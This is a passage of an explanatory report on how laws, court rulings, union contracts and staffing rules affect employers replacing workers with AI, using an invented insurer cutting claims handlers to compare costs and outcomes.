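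Bills that the current Congress doesn't pass will lapse when a new one sits in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The bill on reporting AI layoffs is the most likely of those described here to pass, because it has sponsors from both parties and requires little of employers. A federal ban on replacing workers with AI, or a federal staffing rule, would need the signature of a president who has tried to stop states from regulating AI, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Until at least 2029, such rules are more likely to come from states and union contracts.

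### Could the insurer still go down to three?

For comparison, suppose that each of these rules covered the insurer's claims handling, including those that now apply only to teaching or health benefits:

| Rule | What the insurer would have to do | Could it keep only three handlers? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's layoff notice (SB 951) | List the jobs and tasks that AI took over | Yes |
| California's dismissal rule (SB 947) | Have a person confirm any dismissal that software recommended | Yes |
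| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | Give trained supervisors the power to stop the system | Probably |
| A rule like SB 928 | Make a qualified person the handler of record for each claim | Yes |
| Minnesota's HF4369, if enacted | Give 90 days' notice and offer retraining | Yes, after the transition |
| A rule like the one in Texas | Have people decide every refusal | No, about ten at the old pace |

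Only the last rule reserves more work for people as the business grows. The others require a notice, a procedure or a named person, and a firm can provide any of these with very few staff.

### What a rule needs in order to protect headcount

To protect a set number of jobs, a legislature would first have to define the task that people must do. Requiring "human oversight of claims" is too vague, because a firm could comply by putting one person at a screen. "Deciding whether to refuse a claim, or to pay one above $10,000" is clear enough for an insurer to follow and a court to apply.

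The law would also have to define a measurable human contribution. It could require the handler to record a decision and the reasons for it before seeing the system's recommendation. This would give outsiders a record to compare with the file, instead of only proof that someone signed.

The number of jobs protected depends mostly on how many claims each handler may decide in a day. The insurer receives 800 claims in an eight-hour day. If a fifth of them fall under the definition, people must decide 160. A daily limit of eight decisions per handler would require 20 handlers, and a limit of 16 would require ten. Both limits reserve the same task for people, so an employer with little chance of defeating the law could still halve the number of jobs it protects by lobbying for the higher limit. The $10,000 threshold also matters, because inflation would slowly push more claims above it and require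 more handlers, while raising the threshold would reduce the number required.

Finally, someone has to check that employers comply. SB 928 names no inspector and sets no penalty, and SB 947 relies on the Labor Commissioner and prosecutors to learn of violations. A state insurance department could count handlers from payroll records, but that would show only that the insurer employed 20 people. To find out whether they were deciding claims, the department's inspectors would have to read a sample of the reasons they recorded and check that the insurer had followed their decisions. The penalty would also have to be large enough to deter the insurer, which would save about $1 million a year in pay by dropping from 20 handlers to three. A fine of $500 per violation would do that only if each claim counted as a separate violation and inspectors regularly looked for violations.

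## Do limits on dismissal slow replacement by AI?

Most of the new AI statutes would let the insurer dismiss 97 handlers as long as it followed a procedure. But many countries have older laws that let an employer dismiss people only for certain reasons. Courts in China and Italy have begun to decide whether replacement by AI is one of those reasons.

### What an employer needs in order to dismiss

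In most rich countries, an employer that wants to cut a job needs a legally valid reason, such as falling sales or a genuine reorganisation. The employer must give notice and often severance pay, both of which usually increase with length of service. It may also have to consult a union or a public authority, or look for another job for the worker within the firm. If a court finds the dismissal unfair, it can award compensation and, in some countries, order the employer to take the worker back.

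Employment in most of the United States is "at will", so an employer can dismiss someone for any reason except those the law specifically forbids, such as race or union activity. The law doesn't forbid replacing a person with software. Large employers must give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, but they owe no severance pay unless their contracts require it.

*Recent trends in employment protection legislation* (Georgieff, 2026) compares dismissal rules in 36 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. A worker dismissed after four years gets an average of 1.3 months' notice and 1.1 months' severance pay. The two together range from nothing in the United States to six months' pay in Türkiye. Thirty-one of the 36 countries have stricter rules for mass layoffs than for individual dismissals, and nearly all require the employer to consult a third party or get permission before a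 mass layoff.

At the average rates, notice and severance for 97 handlers with four years' service would cost the insurer $1.16 million, and its AI savings would cover that in less than four months. The accepted grounds for dismissal therefore matter more than the standard payments, because an employer without a valid ground may have to pay much more or keep the worker.

### The Hangzhou case

In November 2022, a man the courts identify only as Zhou joined a technology company in Hangzhou, China, as a quality assurance supervisor earning 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month. According to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case*, he matched users' queries with large language models and filtered out illegal or private content so that the models' answers would be accurate.

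In early 2025 the company proposed to move Zhou to a lower-level job at 15,000 yuan a month, a pay cut of 40 percent. When he refused, it ended his contract, citing a reorganisation and a reduced need for staff, and offered him 311,695 yuan. Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000* reports that Zhou did not learn the company's full reason, that AI could now do the checking, until arbitration.

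Zhou wanted more money and won at arbitration. The company took the dispute to a district court in August 2025 and lost, then appealed to the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court and lost again. The court published the case in April 2026, just before International Workers' Day.

The company had relied on Article 40(3) of China's Labour Contract Law. This lets an employer end a contract if a major change in the "objective circumstances" behind it has made it impossible to perform and the two sides can't agree on new terms. The court held that such a change is typically something like a merger or relocation. Judge Shi Guoqiang found that the company had dismissed Zhou because AI was cheaper, which was not such a change. The company also hadn't shown that the contract was impossible to perform, and the court considered its offer of another job unreasonable because the pay cut was so large.

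The court ordered the company to pay Zhou more than 260,000 yuan, or over ten months of his old salary. This may have been on top of the 311,695 yuan, since the arbitrators had supported his claim for additional compensation. If so, he received almost 23 months' pay in total. Either way, he did not return to his job.

Zhou's work was a form of human oversight, one of the new kinds of work that some economists expect to offset lost jobs. His employer found that a model could check the models' answers. The insurer's three supervisors could lose their jobs in the same way unless a human review rule required the insurer to keep someone in the role. Even then, the insurer could replace them with cheaper workers.

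### Beijing, Rome and the routes left open

An earlier case in Beijing had the same result. Taylor Wessing (2026), an international law firm, describes an employee who had collected map data by hand since July 2009. In early 2024 his employer switched to automated collection with AI and abolished his department. It dismissed him late that year under the same article that Zhou's employer used. He won at arbitration and in two courts, and Beijing's labour authority published the dispute in December 2025 as one of its ten model cases for the year.

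Guidance issued in Beijing in 2024 describes a major change as one the parties could not have foreseen when they signed the contract. The arbitrators and courts held that adopting AI was the employer's business decision and a risk it should have expected, and that by dismissing the worker it had moved the cost of its new technology onto him. The employer also failed to prove that it had tried to agree new terms with him. It owed him double the usual severance pay.

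*Chinese court rules firms can't lay off workers on AI grounds* (Swezey, 2026) reports that the Hangzhou court said companies can't unilaterally dismiss people or cut their pay because of technological progress. But the law still lets employers retrain a worker, move him to a comparable job, or end his contract by mutual agreement under Article 36, usually by paying enough for him to accept. Article 41 also allows layoffs of at least 20 people or a tenth of the workforce, and expressly lists major technological innovation among the grounds, provided the employer follows the required steps. The insurer might therefore find it easier to replace 97 handlers lawfully than a Chinese firm found it to replace a single worker, Zhou.

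Employers in financial trouble have even more room to dismiss workers. In November 2025 a court in Rome upheld the dismissal of a graphic designer employed from March 2022 to May 2023 (Tribunale di Roma, 2025). The company was in an economic crisis and had cut back to its core business. According to Giustizia Insieme, an Italian legal journal, colleagues first took over her tasks and then did what was left partly with AI. Bellini and Nigro (2026), in *Ammesso l'impiego di sistemi di IA nella riorganizzazione aziendale*, stress that the court found the reorganisation genuine.

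The Rome judgment doesn't contradict the Chinese ones, because the laws differ. Together, they suggest that courts will look more closely at why a firm is cutting jobs than at whether it uses AI. In China, a profitable company that admits it replaced someone to save money has a weaker case than one that can show losses. Unlike American executives, who have had reasons to attribute layoffs to AI, Chinese employers now have a reason not to mention it.

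### Two opposite predictions

The simplest economic prediction is that dismissal protection slows automation because it makes restructuring expensive. *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption* (Canton, 2026), a working paper for the European Commission, models a firm that adopts a technology only if the gain exceeds the cost of reorganising its staff, so higher restructuring costs raise the gain it needs. In the model, some firms that adopt the technology hire more people and others cut jobs. Very productive large firms may not adopt it because they have so many people to reorganise.

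These costs can be much larger than the legal minimum. In a Dutch article on the same research, *Nederlandse ontslagbescherming kan adoptie van AI vertragen* (2026), Canton puts the cost of restructuring in the Netherlands at about 2.6 years' salary for each worker involved. It is lower in Denmark and much higher in southern Europe. For the insurer, the range looks like this:

| Cost of each dismissal | Per handler | For 97 handlers | Months of AI savings needed to pay it |
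| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD average notice and severance, 4 years' service | $12,000 | $1.2 million | 3 |
| OECD average notice and severance, 20 years' service | $32,000 | $3.1 million | 9 |
| Same number of months' pay as Zhou's award | $52,000 | $5.0 million | 15 |
| Same, if the award came on top of the first offer | $114,000 | $11.1 million | 33 |
| Dutch restructuring cost | $156,000 | $15.1 million | 45 |

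An insurer that was certain its system would work for ten years would pay any of these sums, but one that feared it would have to rehire people, as Ford and Commonwealth Bank did, would hesitate to pay the Dutch sum. This form of dismissal protection works like a one-off tax on automation, except that much of the money goes to the worker.

The opposite prediction is that strict dismissal law encourages firms to automate because machines are easier to adjust than staff. A firm can switch off a robot when orders fall, but it may have to keep paying its workers. Presidente (2017), in *Labor Services At Will*, puts this into a model in which business conditions change unpredictably. Write *w* for the wage and *r* for the cost of a machine that does the same work. The firm prefers the machine if

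*r* < *w* × exp[*ε*(1 − *f*)*σ*²/2],

where *σ* measures how much costs fluctuate, *ε* how easily the firm can shift production between tasks, and *f* how free it is to adjust its staff. If it can hire and fire at will, *f* is 1 and the firm simply compares *r* with *w*.

Suppose the law leaves no such freedom (*f* = 0) and *ε* is 2. A firm that pays a worker $60,000 a year would accept a machine costing up to about $65,700 if its business were fairly steady (*σ* = 0.3), and up to $77,000 if it were volatile (*σ* = 0.5). Strict dismissal law could therefore lead a firm to buy a machine that costs more than the worker. This would not change the insurer's choice, since it already prefers an $18,000 system to a $60,000 handler. When AI is cheap, the cost of dismissing current staff matters more than the machine's extra flexibility.

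Both predictions can hold in the same firm. The firm may keep workers who would be expensive to dismiss, but buy machines for additional work because new employees would be hard to dismiss later.

### What happened with AI and robots

Canton tests the first prediction with a 2025 survey of almost 15,000 firms in Europe and elsewhere and the OECD's 0-to-6 index of how strictly countries regulate collective dismissals. Across the 12,096 firms in the main analysis, each extra point on the index was associated with a 9.5 percentage point lower chance that a firm used AI, after accounting for differences in productivity, sector, size, exports and access to skilled staff. That gap is large, given that only about 13 percent of Dutch firms use AI. Countries differ most in the share of their big firms that use it.

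For cloud computing, which a firm can usually adopt without reorganising its staff, the difference was 1.9 points and not statistically significant. Canton takes the contrast as a sign that restructuring costs slow the adoption of AI. But the same analysis found a 9.9 point difference for digital security, and a firm rarely has to dismiss people to protect its computers. Countries with strict dismissal law may therefore have other features that slow the adoption of new technology in general. The result is a correlation between countries, so it can't show which explanation is right.

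Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence: what drives adoption in EU countries?*, address part of this problem by comparing 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. If dismissal law slows the use of AI, it should do so most in industries with high staff turnover. They find that strict rules on hiring and firing are associated with less AI use in those industries. This is still an association, but a general national reluctance to use new technology would not easily explain it.

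Industrial robots provide a longer record. In *Robots and Labor Regulation*, Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto (2022) studied eight sectors outside services in 19 countries between 2006 and 2016. They scored the strictness of each country's dismissal law from 0 to 1 and measured how many robots each sector added relative to its workforce. The average increase was about 6 robots per 1,000 workers. In a sector with typical capital needs, a country whose law was stricter by one standard deviation (0.16 on the scale) added 2.7 to 4.4 fewer robots per 1,000 workers, depending on which other factors the analysis controlled for.

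The association was much weaker, and no longer statistically significant, in sectors with very expensive equipment. Traverso and colleagues suggest that workers who are hard to dismiss have more bargaining power when they can halt an expensive plant, which gives the firm a reason to replace them. They found a consistent link for "substantive" limits on dismissal, which restrict when an employer may dismiss someone, but not for procedural requirements. This suggests that laws requiring only a notice or a form may do little to slow replacement. Traverso and colleagues are "very cautious" about claiming that the laws caused the differences, partly because governments may have written the laws with future technology in mind.

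Presidente reached a different result with data on robots in 18 sectors of 14 countries from 1993 to 2013. Stricter dismissal law was associated with more robots per worker, especially in sectors with volatile output. The study compares countries before and after they changed their laws, which gives stronger evidence of cause and effect than comparing countries at one time. After Finland tightened its rules in 2001, its most volatile sectors added more robots than the same sectors in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, which had made no such change. However, in the main statistical models, dismissal law had no significant effect beyond its extra effect in volatile sectors, so they don't show that strict law increases automation everywhere.

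*Employment Protection and the Direction of Technology Adoption* (Manera and Uccioli, 2024) gives some support for Presidente's mechanism. It examines manufacturers in 18 European countries, five of which made temporary workers much easier to employ. After these reforms, the share of innovative firms that only changed how they produced things, often to cut labour costs, fell by 35 percent, while the share that introduced new products rose by 15 percent. When labour became more flexible, firms had less reason to look for ways to do without it. This study also follows reforms over time, but the reforms concerned temporary contracts, not the dismissal of permanent staff.

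The studies measure different technologies, and those on AI are the most relevant here. They tend to support the first prediction, so strict dismissal law probably slows AI adoption in large existing firms. They don't show how many jobs the law saves, because a firm can adopt AI without dismissing anyone, and a firm that avoids AI may lose business to a rival that uses it. Traverso and colleagues expect the relationship to change as machines get better at replacing people. The tendency to automate where workers were hard to dismiss was already stronger after 2011 than before.

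### The unions' reply

Trade unions dispute the claim that dismissal protection holds AI back. In May 2026 TUAC, which represents unions at the OECD, published *Employment Protection Works* in response to an OECD report that named strict protection as a potential key reason why continental Europe lags the United States in high technology. TUAC instead blames Europe's fragmented capital markets, shortage of venture capital and weaker links between universities and industry. It adds that countries with very different levels of protection often have similarly low investment in AI.

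These are good explanations for why Europe has fewer companies that build AI, but they are less convincing for why a large insurer doesn't use AI, since an insurer doesn't need venture capital to buy a subscription. TUAC makes a stronger case when it argues that secure workers have more reason to learn skills specific to their firm, and that studies don't consistently find higher unemployment in countries with stronger protection.

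TUAC also cites an OECD study of Italy's 2015 reform, which weakened protection against dismissal in firms with more than 15 employees. Productivity in the affected firms rose by an average of 1 percent a year over five years, while workers' share of income fell by up to 0.7 percent. TUAC concludes that employers kept the gains. But the study suggests that the old rules had held productivity back, which weakens TUAC's wider argument.

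If dismissal law doesn't slow the adoption of AI, as the unions argue, it can't do much to delay the loss of jobs to AI. The Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC) defends dismissal law mainly for other reasons, including protection from arbitrary treatment, a steady income and the freedom to report unsafe conditions.

### Posts that disappear without a dismissal

Dismissal law protects people who already have a job, but it doesn't require employers to replace those who leave. An insurer with 100 handlers that lost ten a year and replaced none would have three left in just under ten years. Over that time it would save roughly half as much as if it had dismissed 97 at once. Much of the harm would fall on young people looking for their first job.

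Strict dismissal rules may slow replacement by AI, because people in secure jobs are less likely to quit. Georgieff's review of the research finds that dismissal law reduces voluntary departures as well as layoffs. But such law also reduces hiring, and strict rules are associated with slower adoption of technology and less movement of workers to more productive firms.

An employer can also hire people whom the law protects less. In all the OECD countries with data, a fixed-term contract can end on its agreed date with few or no restrictions. In about a quarter of them, an employer who uses a series of very short contracts can end the job at almost any time and at virtually no cost. The insurer could put new handlers on three-month contracts and stop renewing them when the AI system was ready. It could also send claims to an outside company and later cancel the contract.

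Italian firms that automate rely more on temporary, on-call and freelance workers. *The complementarity between automation and flexible labour contracts* (Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto, 2025) followed about 10,450 firms between 2015 and 2018, of which some 1,900 invested in robots, connected devices, big data or augmented reality. These firms increased their number of such workers by about nine percentage points more than similar firms that did not invest. They also hired more people overall, but the number of jobs they ended did not differ significantly. The results are associations, since growing firms may both automate and want flexible staff, but they show why a count of dismissals could miss much of automation's effect on job security.

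Governments can close part of this gap by restricting temporary contracts. Georgieff reports that such reforms in Italy, Portugal and Spain seem to have reduced temporary employment and generally increased permanent employment, with little effect on total employment. Temporary workers still made up 15 to 16 percent of employees in these countries in 2024, compared with 12 percent across the EU members of the OECD.

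No restriction on contracts would affect a new insurer that opens with three supervisors and an AI system, because it has nobody to dismiss. Canton found that start-ups were 17 percentage points more likely to use AI than other firms. If strict law slows AI adoption only at older insurers, customers may gradually move to the new one. The older insurers' protected claims handlers could then be dismissed because of falling sales, a reason courts readily accept.

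The delay can still help those handlers. Georgieff cites a Swedish study in which workers with longer notice periods spent less time out of work and earned more in their next jobs. They searched more effectively while still employed. An extra three months' notice for 97 handlers would cost the insurer at most $1.5 million in pay, and less if they kept handling claims until they left.

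## What rules requiring a minimum number of workers have done

A minimum staffing rule, unlike dismissal law, makes an employer replace workers who leave. It is also the most direct response to an insurer that wants to cut its handlers from 100 to three, because the law can require a higher number. Governments and unions have tried such rules on trains and docks and in petrol stations, shops and hospital wards, in some cases for decades.

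Critics call these rules "featherbedding", which means making an employer pay for more people than the work needs. In 1963, Time magazine described it as the "purposeful spreading out of work to make jobs". Defenders nearly always reply that the extra person keeps others safe. Sometimes this is still true, and sometimes it was true when the rule began but no longer is.

### Firemen on diesel locomotives

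The fireman on a steam locomotive shovelled coal and tended the fire. Diesel locomotives have no fire, but in 1937 most US railroads agreed with the firemen's union to keep a fireman on nearly all of them. Emergency Board No. 208 (1985), a panel President Reagan appointed when a labor dispute threatened to stop the trains, recounts the history. The promise cost little at first, because the railroads had 218 diesels and 43,624 steam locomotives. In 1950 the union even held a six-day strike to get a second fireman on long-distance diesels. By about 1960 diesels had replaced steam, and the rule's coverage had grown from half a percent of locomotives to almost all of them.

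A presidential commission studied the railroads' work rules for 13 months and concluded in 1962 that thousands of firemen were not essential to safety or efficiency. Talks failed, and in August 1963 Congress prevented a national strike by ordering binding arbitration. The arbitrators let the railroads phase out most of the roughly 30,000 firemen's jobs on freight and yard locomotives, but the union could keep 10 percent of the jobs in each district. Firemen with up to two years' service lost their jobs but received severance pay. Railroads could move those with two to ten years' service to comparable jobs, with earnings guaranteed for five years, and most of those with more than ten years could stay. About 18,000 firemen lost their jobs in the two years the arbitrators' ruling was in effect.

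Emergency Board No. 177 (1970) quotes the arbitrators' finding that there was "no evidence" for the charge that firemen did no useful work. Firemen kept watch, made minor repairs and helped the engineer, who drives the train. But on a freight train the head brakeman usually sat in the same cab and could do much of this work. A job can therefore involve useful work and still be unnecessary if another worker is already there to do it.

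The union argued in 1970 that accident rates had risen as the number of firemen fell, and it presented medical evidence about the stress of working without one. The railroads disputed the link, and the board did not find the new evidence strong enough to overturn earlier findings. The 20,000 remaining firemen cost the railroads $179 million a year, and restoring the 18,000 lost jobs would have cost another $233 million, or about $12,900 per job. The total would have equalled about two thirds of the railroads' net operating income in 1969. The railroads said that eliminating those 18,000 jobs had saved them more than $1 billion in six years.

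In 1972 the union and the railroads gave firemen a more useful role, as trainees for the engineer's job. About 5,000 firemen's jobs were left in 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen’s Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*. Emergency Board No. 208 recommended ending these jobs by not replacing firemen who left, and the union and railroads agreed later that year. The union had kept some of the jobs for 22 years after arbitrators found most of them unnecessary, which the board called "a tribute to their bargaining efforts".

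### Two people on a freight train

American train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s. The two who remain do mostly different work, unlike the fireman and the brakeman. The engineer drives, while the conductor looks after the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. In 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) ruled that most trains must keep both.

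The FRA began to consider such a rule after an oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013, killing 47 people. In 2019 it dropped the idea because its accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe. A court threw out that decision, and the FRA later issued a rule. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026).

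The FRA still had no statistics showing that one-person crews cause more accidents. It relied on research into the mental demands of the job, a rise of more than 40 percent in the rate of accidents involving human error between 2013 and 2022, and the growing length of trains, some of them nearly three miles long. It also heard from railway workers, including a former engineer who described a conductor running out onto the nose of the locomotive to warn a child who had not reacted to the horn. The court accepted this evidence because major rail accidents are rare, so people could die before there was proof. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* replies that one-person crews have been operating safely.

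The rule makes exceptions in case the critics are right. Smaller railroads can use one-person crews in many cases if they notify the FRA and follow certain safety rules. The largest railroads must first show that one person would be at least as safe as two, then report each year on how their one-person crews perform. Firemen's jobs lasted so long partly because the 1937 agreement had no such test.

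The FRA estimated that the two-person crew rule would cost only $6.6 million over ten years, since most trains already had two people. The railroads say this ignores their largest cost, the wages they could have saved with smaller crews. The rule therefore protects jobs that railroads may want to cut in the future more than jobs they would cut today. The railroads have asked the Trump administration to repeal the rule (FreightWaves, *Railroads want feds to scrap 2-person train crew rule*), but the administration defended it in court. One group of Union Pacific workers also has this protection by contract, with a $27,500 signing bonus (Luczak, *UP, SMART-TD Ratify Agreement*).

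The rule sets the number of people per train, so a railroad can still cut staff by running fewer, longer trains. Doing so would worsen one of the safety problems the FRA cited.

### Petrol attendants in New Jersey and Oregon

New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949 and Oregon followed in 1951. Oregon legislators cited safety, jobs and the difficulty some elderly and disabled people would have at the pump (East Oregonian's *How will self-serve gas stations impact Oregonians?* (2023)). The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (2026) adds that New Jersey's larger stations asked for the ban to avoid the competition. It also says the danger may have been real, because pumps were riskier then.

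*Self Service Gas and Taxes* (Oregon Office of Economic Analysis, 2012) gives a rough estimate of how many jobs the ban kept. Oregon's stations employed 9,810 people. At the rate in neighbouring Washington, which allowed self-service, they would have employed 7,403. The difference is 2,407 jobs, about a quarter of Oregon's total. However, the two states' stations may differ in other ways, such as the size of their shops.

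Oregon's partial repeal in 2018 made it possible to measure the effect on prices. Reason's *Study: Jersey Girls' Refusal To Pump Gas Is Costing Everyone a Lot of Money* reports that the economist Vitor Melo, using daily prices from 2016 to 2019, found that petrol became 4.4 cents a gallon cheaper in rural counties after they allowed self-service. That saves a household with three drivers $90 a year. A brief from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, predicts a larger drop in Oregon's cities and in New Jersey, where wages are higher.

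These figures imply that the ban cost drivers roughly $25,000 a year for each job it kept, assuming that a station sells 1.5 million gallons a year. At that volume, 4.4 cents a gallon comes to $66,000 per station. Oregon had 915 stations, so the ban kept about 2.6 extra jobs at each. The cost per job is close to a year's pay in a low-wage job, so much of the money may have gone to attendants, but drivers were paying for something most of them could do themselves.

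Oregon ended the rest of its ban on self-service gas in August 2023, after 72 years (Fortune, 2023), but kept some protection for attendants. Trueherz (2024), in *How Many Oregonians Does It Take to Fill a Tank?*, reports that stations in cities may offer self-service at up to half their pumps and must still have an attendant. The new law also requires the same prices at both kinds of pump, according to Convenience Store News, so a station can't give a discount to drivers who serve themselves, although competition from other stations may still push its prices down. A grocery workers' union predicted job losses, but the requirement to keep an attendant limits how many jobs can be lost.

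New Jersey still bans drivers from pumping their own gas after 77 years. Phil Murphy, then its governor, said in 2019 that trying to repeal the ban would be "political suicide", according to The Conversation's *Why Jersey girls and guys still don't pump their own gas*. The ban costs each driver only a few cents a gallon, and many like the service, so few politicians would gain much from repealing it.

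### Dockworkers who sold their work rules

Dockworkers on the US West Coast instead traded work rules for benefits in 1960. Their contracts had limited the weight of each load, required extra handling of cargo and fixed the size of work gangs. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) removed many of these restrictions. Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* explains that employers gained the freedom to use machines and smaller gangs in exchange for benefits meant to protect workers from the effects. Employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings.

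The bargain changed what the union wanted, because members whose incomes were safer had less reason to fear machines that made their work lighter. The union soon complained that employers were getting more output by working people harder instead of buying machines. Air Freight News reports that in 1963 the union's leader, Harry Bridges, demanded forklifts and faster mechanisation while the employers resisted.

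The fund was for fully registered dockworkers, so workers with casual or less secure status gained much less. Shipping containers then greatly reduced dock work, and a long strike followed in 1971. But the two sides made a similar exchange in 2002, when employers brought in scanners and remote cameras. The technology would eliminate 400 to 600 clerks' jobs, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Union Calls It a Win*, but existing clerks were guaranteed work until they retired, and union members would operate the new equipment.

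The union on the East and Gulf coasts has taken a harder line. After a three-day strike in October 2024, it won a contract that runs until September 2030, raises pay by about 62 percent and bars fully automated equipment. Ports may introduce semi-automated equipment only if they also add union jobs. The contract protects future dockworkers as well as current ones. But it also limits the savings from automation that would help employers pay such high wages, so they have good reason to challenge these terms when the contract expires.

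### Self-checkout in Long Beach

In September 2025, Long Beach, California, began requiring grocery and drug stores to have one employee for every three self-checkout stations. This employee can't do other work at the same time, and the store must also keep an ordinary checkout open (California Workplace Law Blog, *City of Long Beach Staffing for Self-Check Out Ordinance Takes Effect*, 2025). Supporters said that workers had been overseeing as many as five or six machines, which encouraged theft and left frustrated customers without help (LAist). A council member spoke of threats and violence against staff. Store owners called the law a thinly veiled attempt to make them hire more union members (Long Beach Post).

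The law covers more than a dozen stores. At least four of them, all owned by the same company, responded by closing their self-checkouts. A Vons store put up a sign blaming the ordinance. Ralphs, a rival, kept its machines running at first.

Closing the machines might create more jobs than staffing them as the rule requires. Suppose a store has six machines, one attendant and as much self-checkout business as three cashiers could handle. To keep all six machines open, it must hire a second attendant. If it closes them and wants to serve customers as quickly as before, it must replace the attendant with three cashiers. But it could also close them without hiring anyone and let the queues grow, or switch off three machines and keep its single attendant. Each of these ways of closing machines leaves customers worse off, and only some add jobs. Judging the rule would require figures on hours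 worked, thefts and injuries before and after it took effect.

Other governments have passed rules without waiting for such figures. Costa Mesa and Santa Ana, also in California, adopted virtually identical rules in 2026, and Rhode Island passed its own law on self-checkout, according to the law firm Littler.

### A person in the driverless truck

Bills to keep people in driverless vehicles have had less success, and governors vetoed them in California and Colorado. The Teamsters still want a safety driver in every robotaxi. Many state bills would protect truck drivers and other workers from replacement, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to Regulate Workplace Tech as Automation, Monitoring Spread Across Sectors* (2025), while technology companies lobby for laws authorising autonomous vehicles and for federal limits on state rules.

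Requiring a person on board a driverless truck could cost a company much more than the driver's wage, because the company might also lose much of the benefit of a truck that can run without rest breaks. US rules generally let a truck driver drive for 11 hours and then require 10 hours off. A driverless truck could cover 1,200 miles at 60 miles an hour in 20 hours. If the law required one person on board and counted the whole trip as driving, the truck would have to stop for 10 hours, and the trip would take 30.

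A driver might still be useful in a self-driving truck to secure a loose load, put out warning signs after a breakdown or help at the scene of a crash, much as a conductor does on a train. But people find it hard to stay alert while a machine drives for hours, so they may be poor at taking over in an emergency. A driver who can't take over has little else to do, and a roadside repair crew might do that work for many trucks. As with train crews, a fair rule would let a company remove the driver once it had shown that the truck was at least as safe without one.

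### Nurses and patients

California also has one of the best-known staffing rules, a limit on how many patients a hospital nurse may care for. The legislature passed it in 1999 to protect patients, and it took effect in 2004. A nurse may have at most two patients in intensive care and at most five on a general medical or surgical ward.

The rule did change staffing. Linda Aiken and colleagues (2010) surveyed some 22,000 nurses and found that those on medical and surgical wards in California had about two fewer patients each than those in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. They estimated that with California's staffing, deaths after surgery would have been about 14 percent lower in New Jersey and 11 percent lower in Pennsylvania. Hospitals with more nurses may also be better in other ways, so comparing hospitals can't show whether the extra nurses prevented deaths. Andrew Cook and colleagues (2012)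 followed Californian hospitals as the rule took effect and found more nurses but no clear improvement in the patient safety measures they examined.

Better evidence comes from Queensland, Australia, which set minimum nurse-to-patient ratios in 27 public hospitals in 2016. Matthew McHugh and colleagues (2021) compared these hospitals with 28 that had no such rule. After the change, the odds that a patient would die within 30 days fell by 11 percent in the hospitals with ratios and did not change significantly in the others. Shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice what the extra nurses cost.

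A hospital can't easily avoid this rule by reorganising, because the rule sets a minimum number of nurses per patient. If software takes over a nurse's paperwork, she has more time for the same patients, and the benefit seems to come from that extra time. A rule that set a minimum number of nurses per computer would have given hospitals a reason to buy fewer computers.

### Keeping a post or keeping a person

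The firemen's and petrol attendants' jobs outlived the reasons for them because the rules fixed a number of workers and gave nobody the task of checking later whether it was still needed. The nurses' rule has the best supporting evidence, since researchers have measured what happens to patients. The evidence for conductors is weaker, but the annual reports from one-person crews should improve it. A staffing rule for claims handlers would need a similar test, perhaps a comparison of the number of wrong refusals at offices with more and fewer staff.

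Such tests matter less when the aim is to protect the workers themselves. The insurer could face a permanent minimum of 65 handlers, or it could promise its current 100 that it will dismiss none of them and then leave vacancies unfilled. Suppose ten leave at the end of each year, AI takes over the work that nobody is there to do, and the insurer eventually keeps three supervisors:

| | Permanent minimum of 65 handlers | Nobody dismissed, leavers not replaced |
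| --- | --- | --- |
| Handlers the insurer may dismiss at once | 35 | 0 |
| Handlers after ten years | 65 | 3 |
| Insurer's savings over the first ten years | $14.7 million | $18.9 million |
| Savings in each later year | $1.5 million | $4.0 million |

The promise is better for both the current handlers and the insurer. It also leaves savings, and the handlers could claim a share, as the dockworkers did. The minimum is better only for people who want to become handlers later, and it may keep them in work that no longer needs doing.

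The railroads and the firemen could have made a bargain like this much earlier. The 1962 commission proposed that the railroads hire no new firemen for freight and yard work, keep everyone with ten years' service, and give the others severance pay, retraining and priority for other railroad jobs. A fireman with five years' service would have received 60 percent of his old pay for three years. The two sides could not agree, and in 1970 they were still negotiating over how to share the savings.

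## Who gains and who pays when AI use is limited

Suppose a law requires the invented insurer to keep 40 people instead of three. The cost depends on how the extra 37 spend their day. If each handles a full load of claims, the insurer pays $60,000 for work that its AI system would do for $18,000, and the law costs

37 × ($60,000 − $18,000) = $1.554 million a year,

or $42,000 per job. If the system still does all the work and the 37 only sign, the insurer pays twice for the same claims. The law then costs $2.22 million a year, or $60,000 per job.

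A handler may gain much less from keeping her job than the job costs. If she could earn $44,400 elsewhere, keeping it leaves her $15,600 a year better off. If she could find no other work, she gains her whole salary.

| What the handler does | Her pay without the law | Cost to others | Her gain | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handles claims | $44,400 | $42,000 | $15,600 | −$26,400 |
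| Handles claims | Nothing | $42,000 | $60,000 | +$18,000 |
| Only signs | $44,400 | $60,000 | $15,600 | −$44,400 |
| Only signs | Nothing | $60,000 | $60,000 | $0 |

The table leaves out unemployment benefits and the value of free time. The law creates more value than it costs only when the handler does real work and nobody else would hire her. So a limit on AI is easier to defend when jobs are scarce than when other employers are short of staff.

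### Customers, owners and rivals

The law adds $7.77 to the cost of each of the insurer's roughly 200,000 claims a year. If the insurer has many competitors and the law covers all of them, premiums rise to cover the cost, so customers pay it. If one policyholder in ten makes a claim each year, the added cost is 78 cents a year per policy, or $1.11 if the 37 workers only sign.

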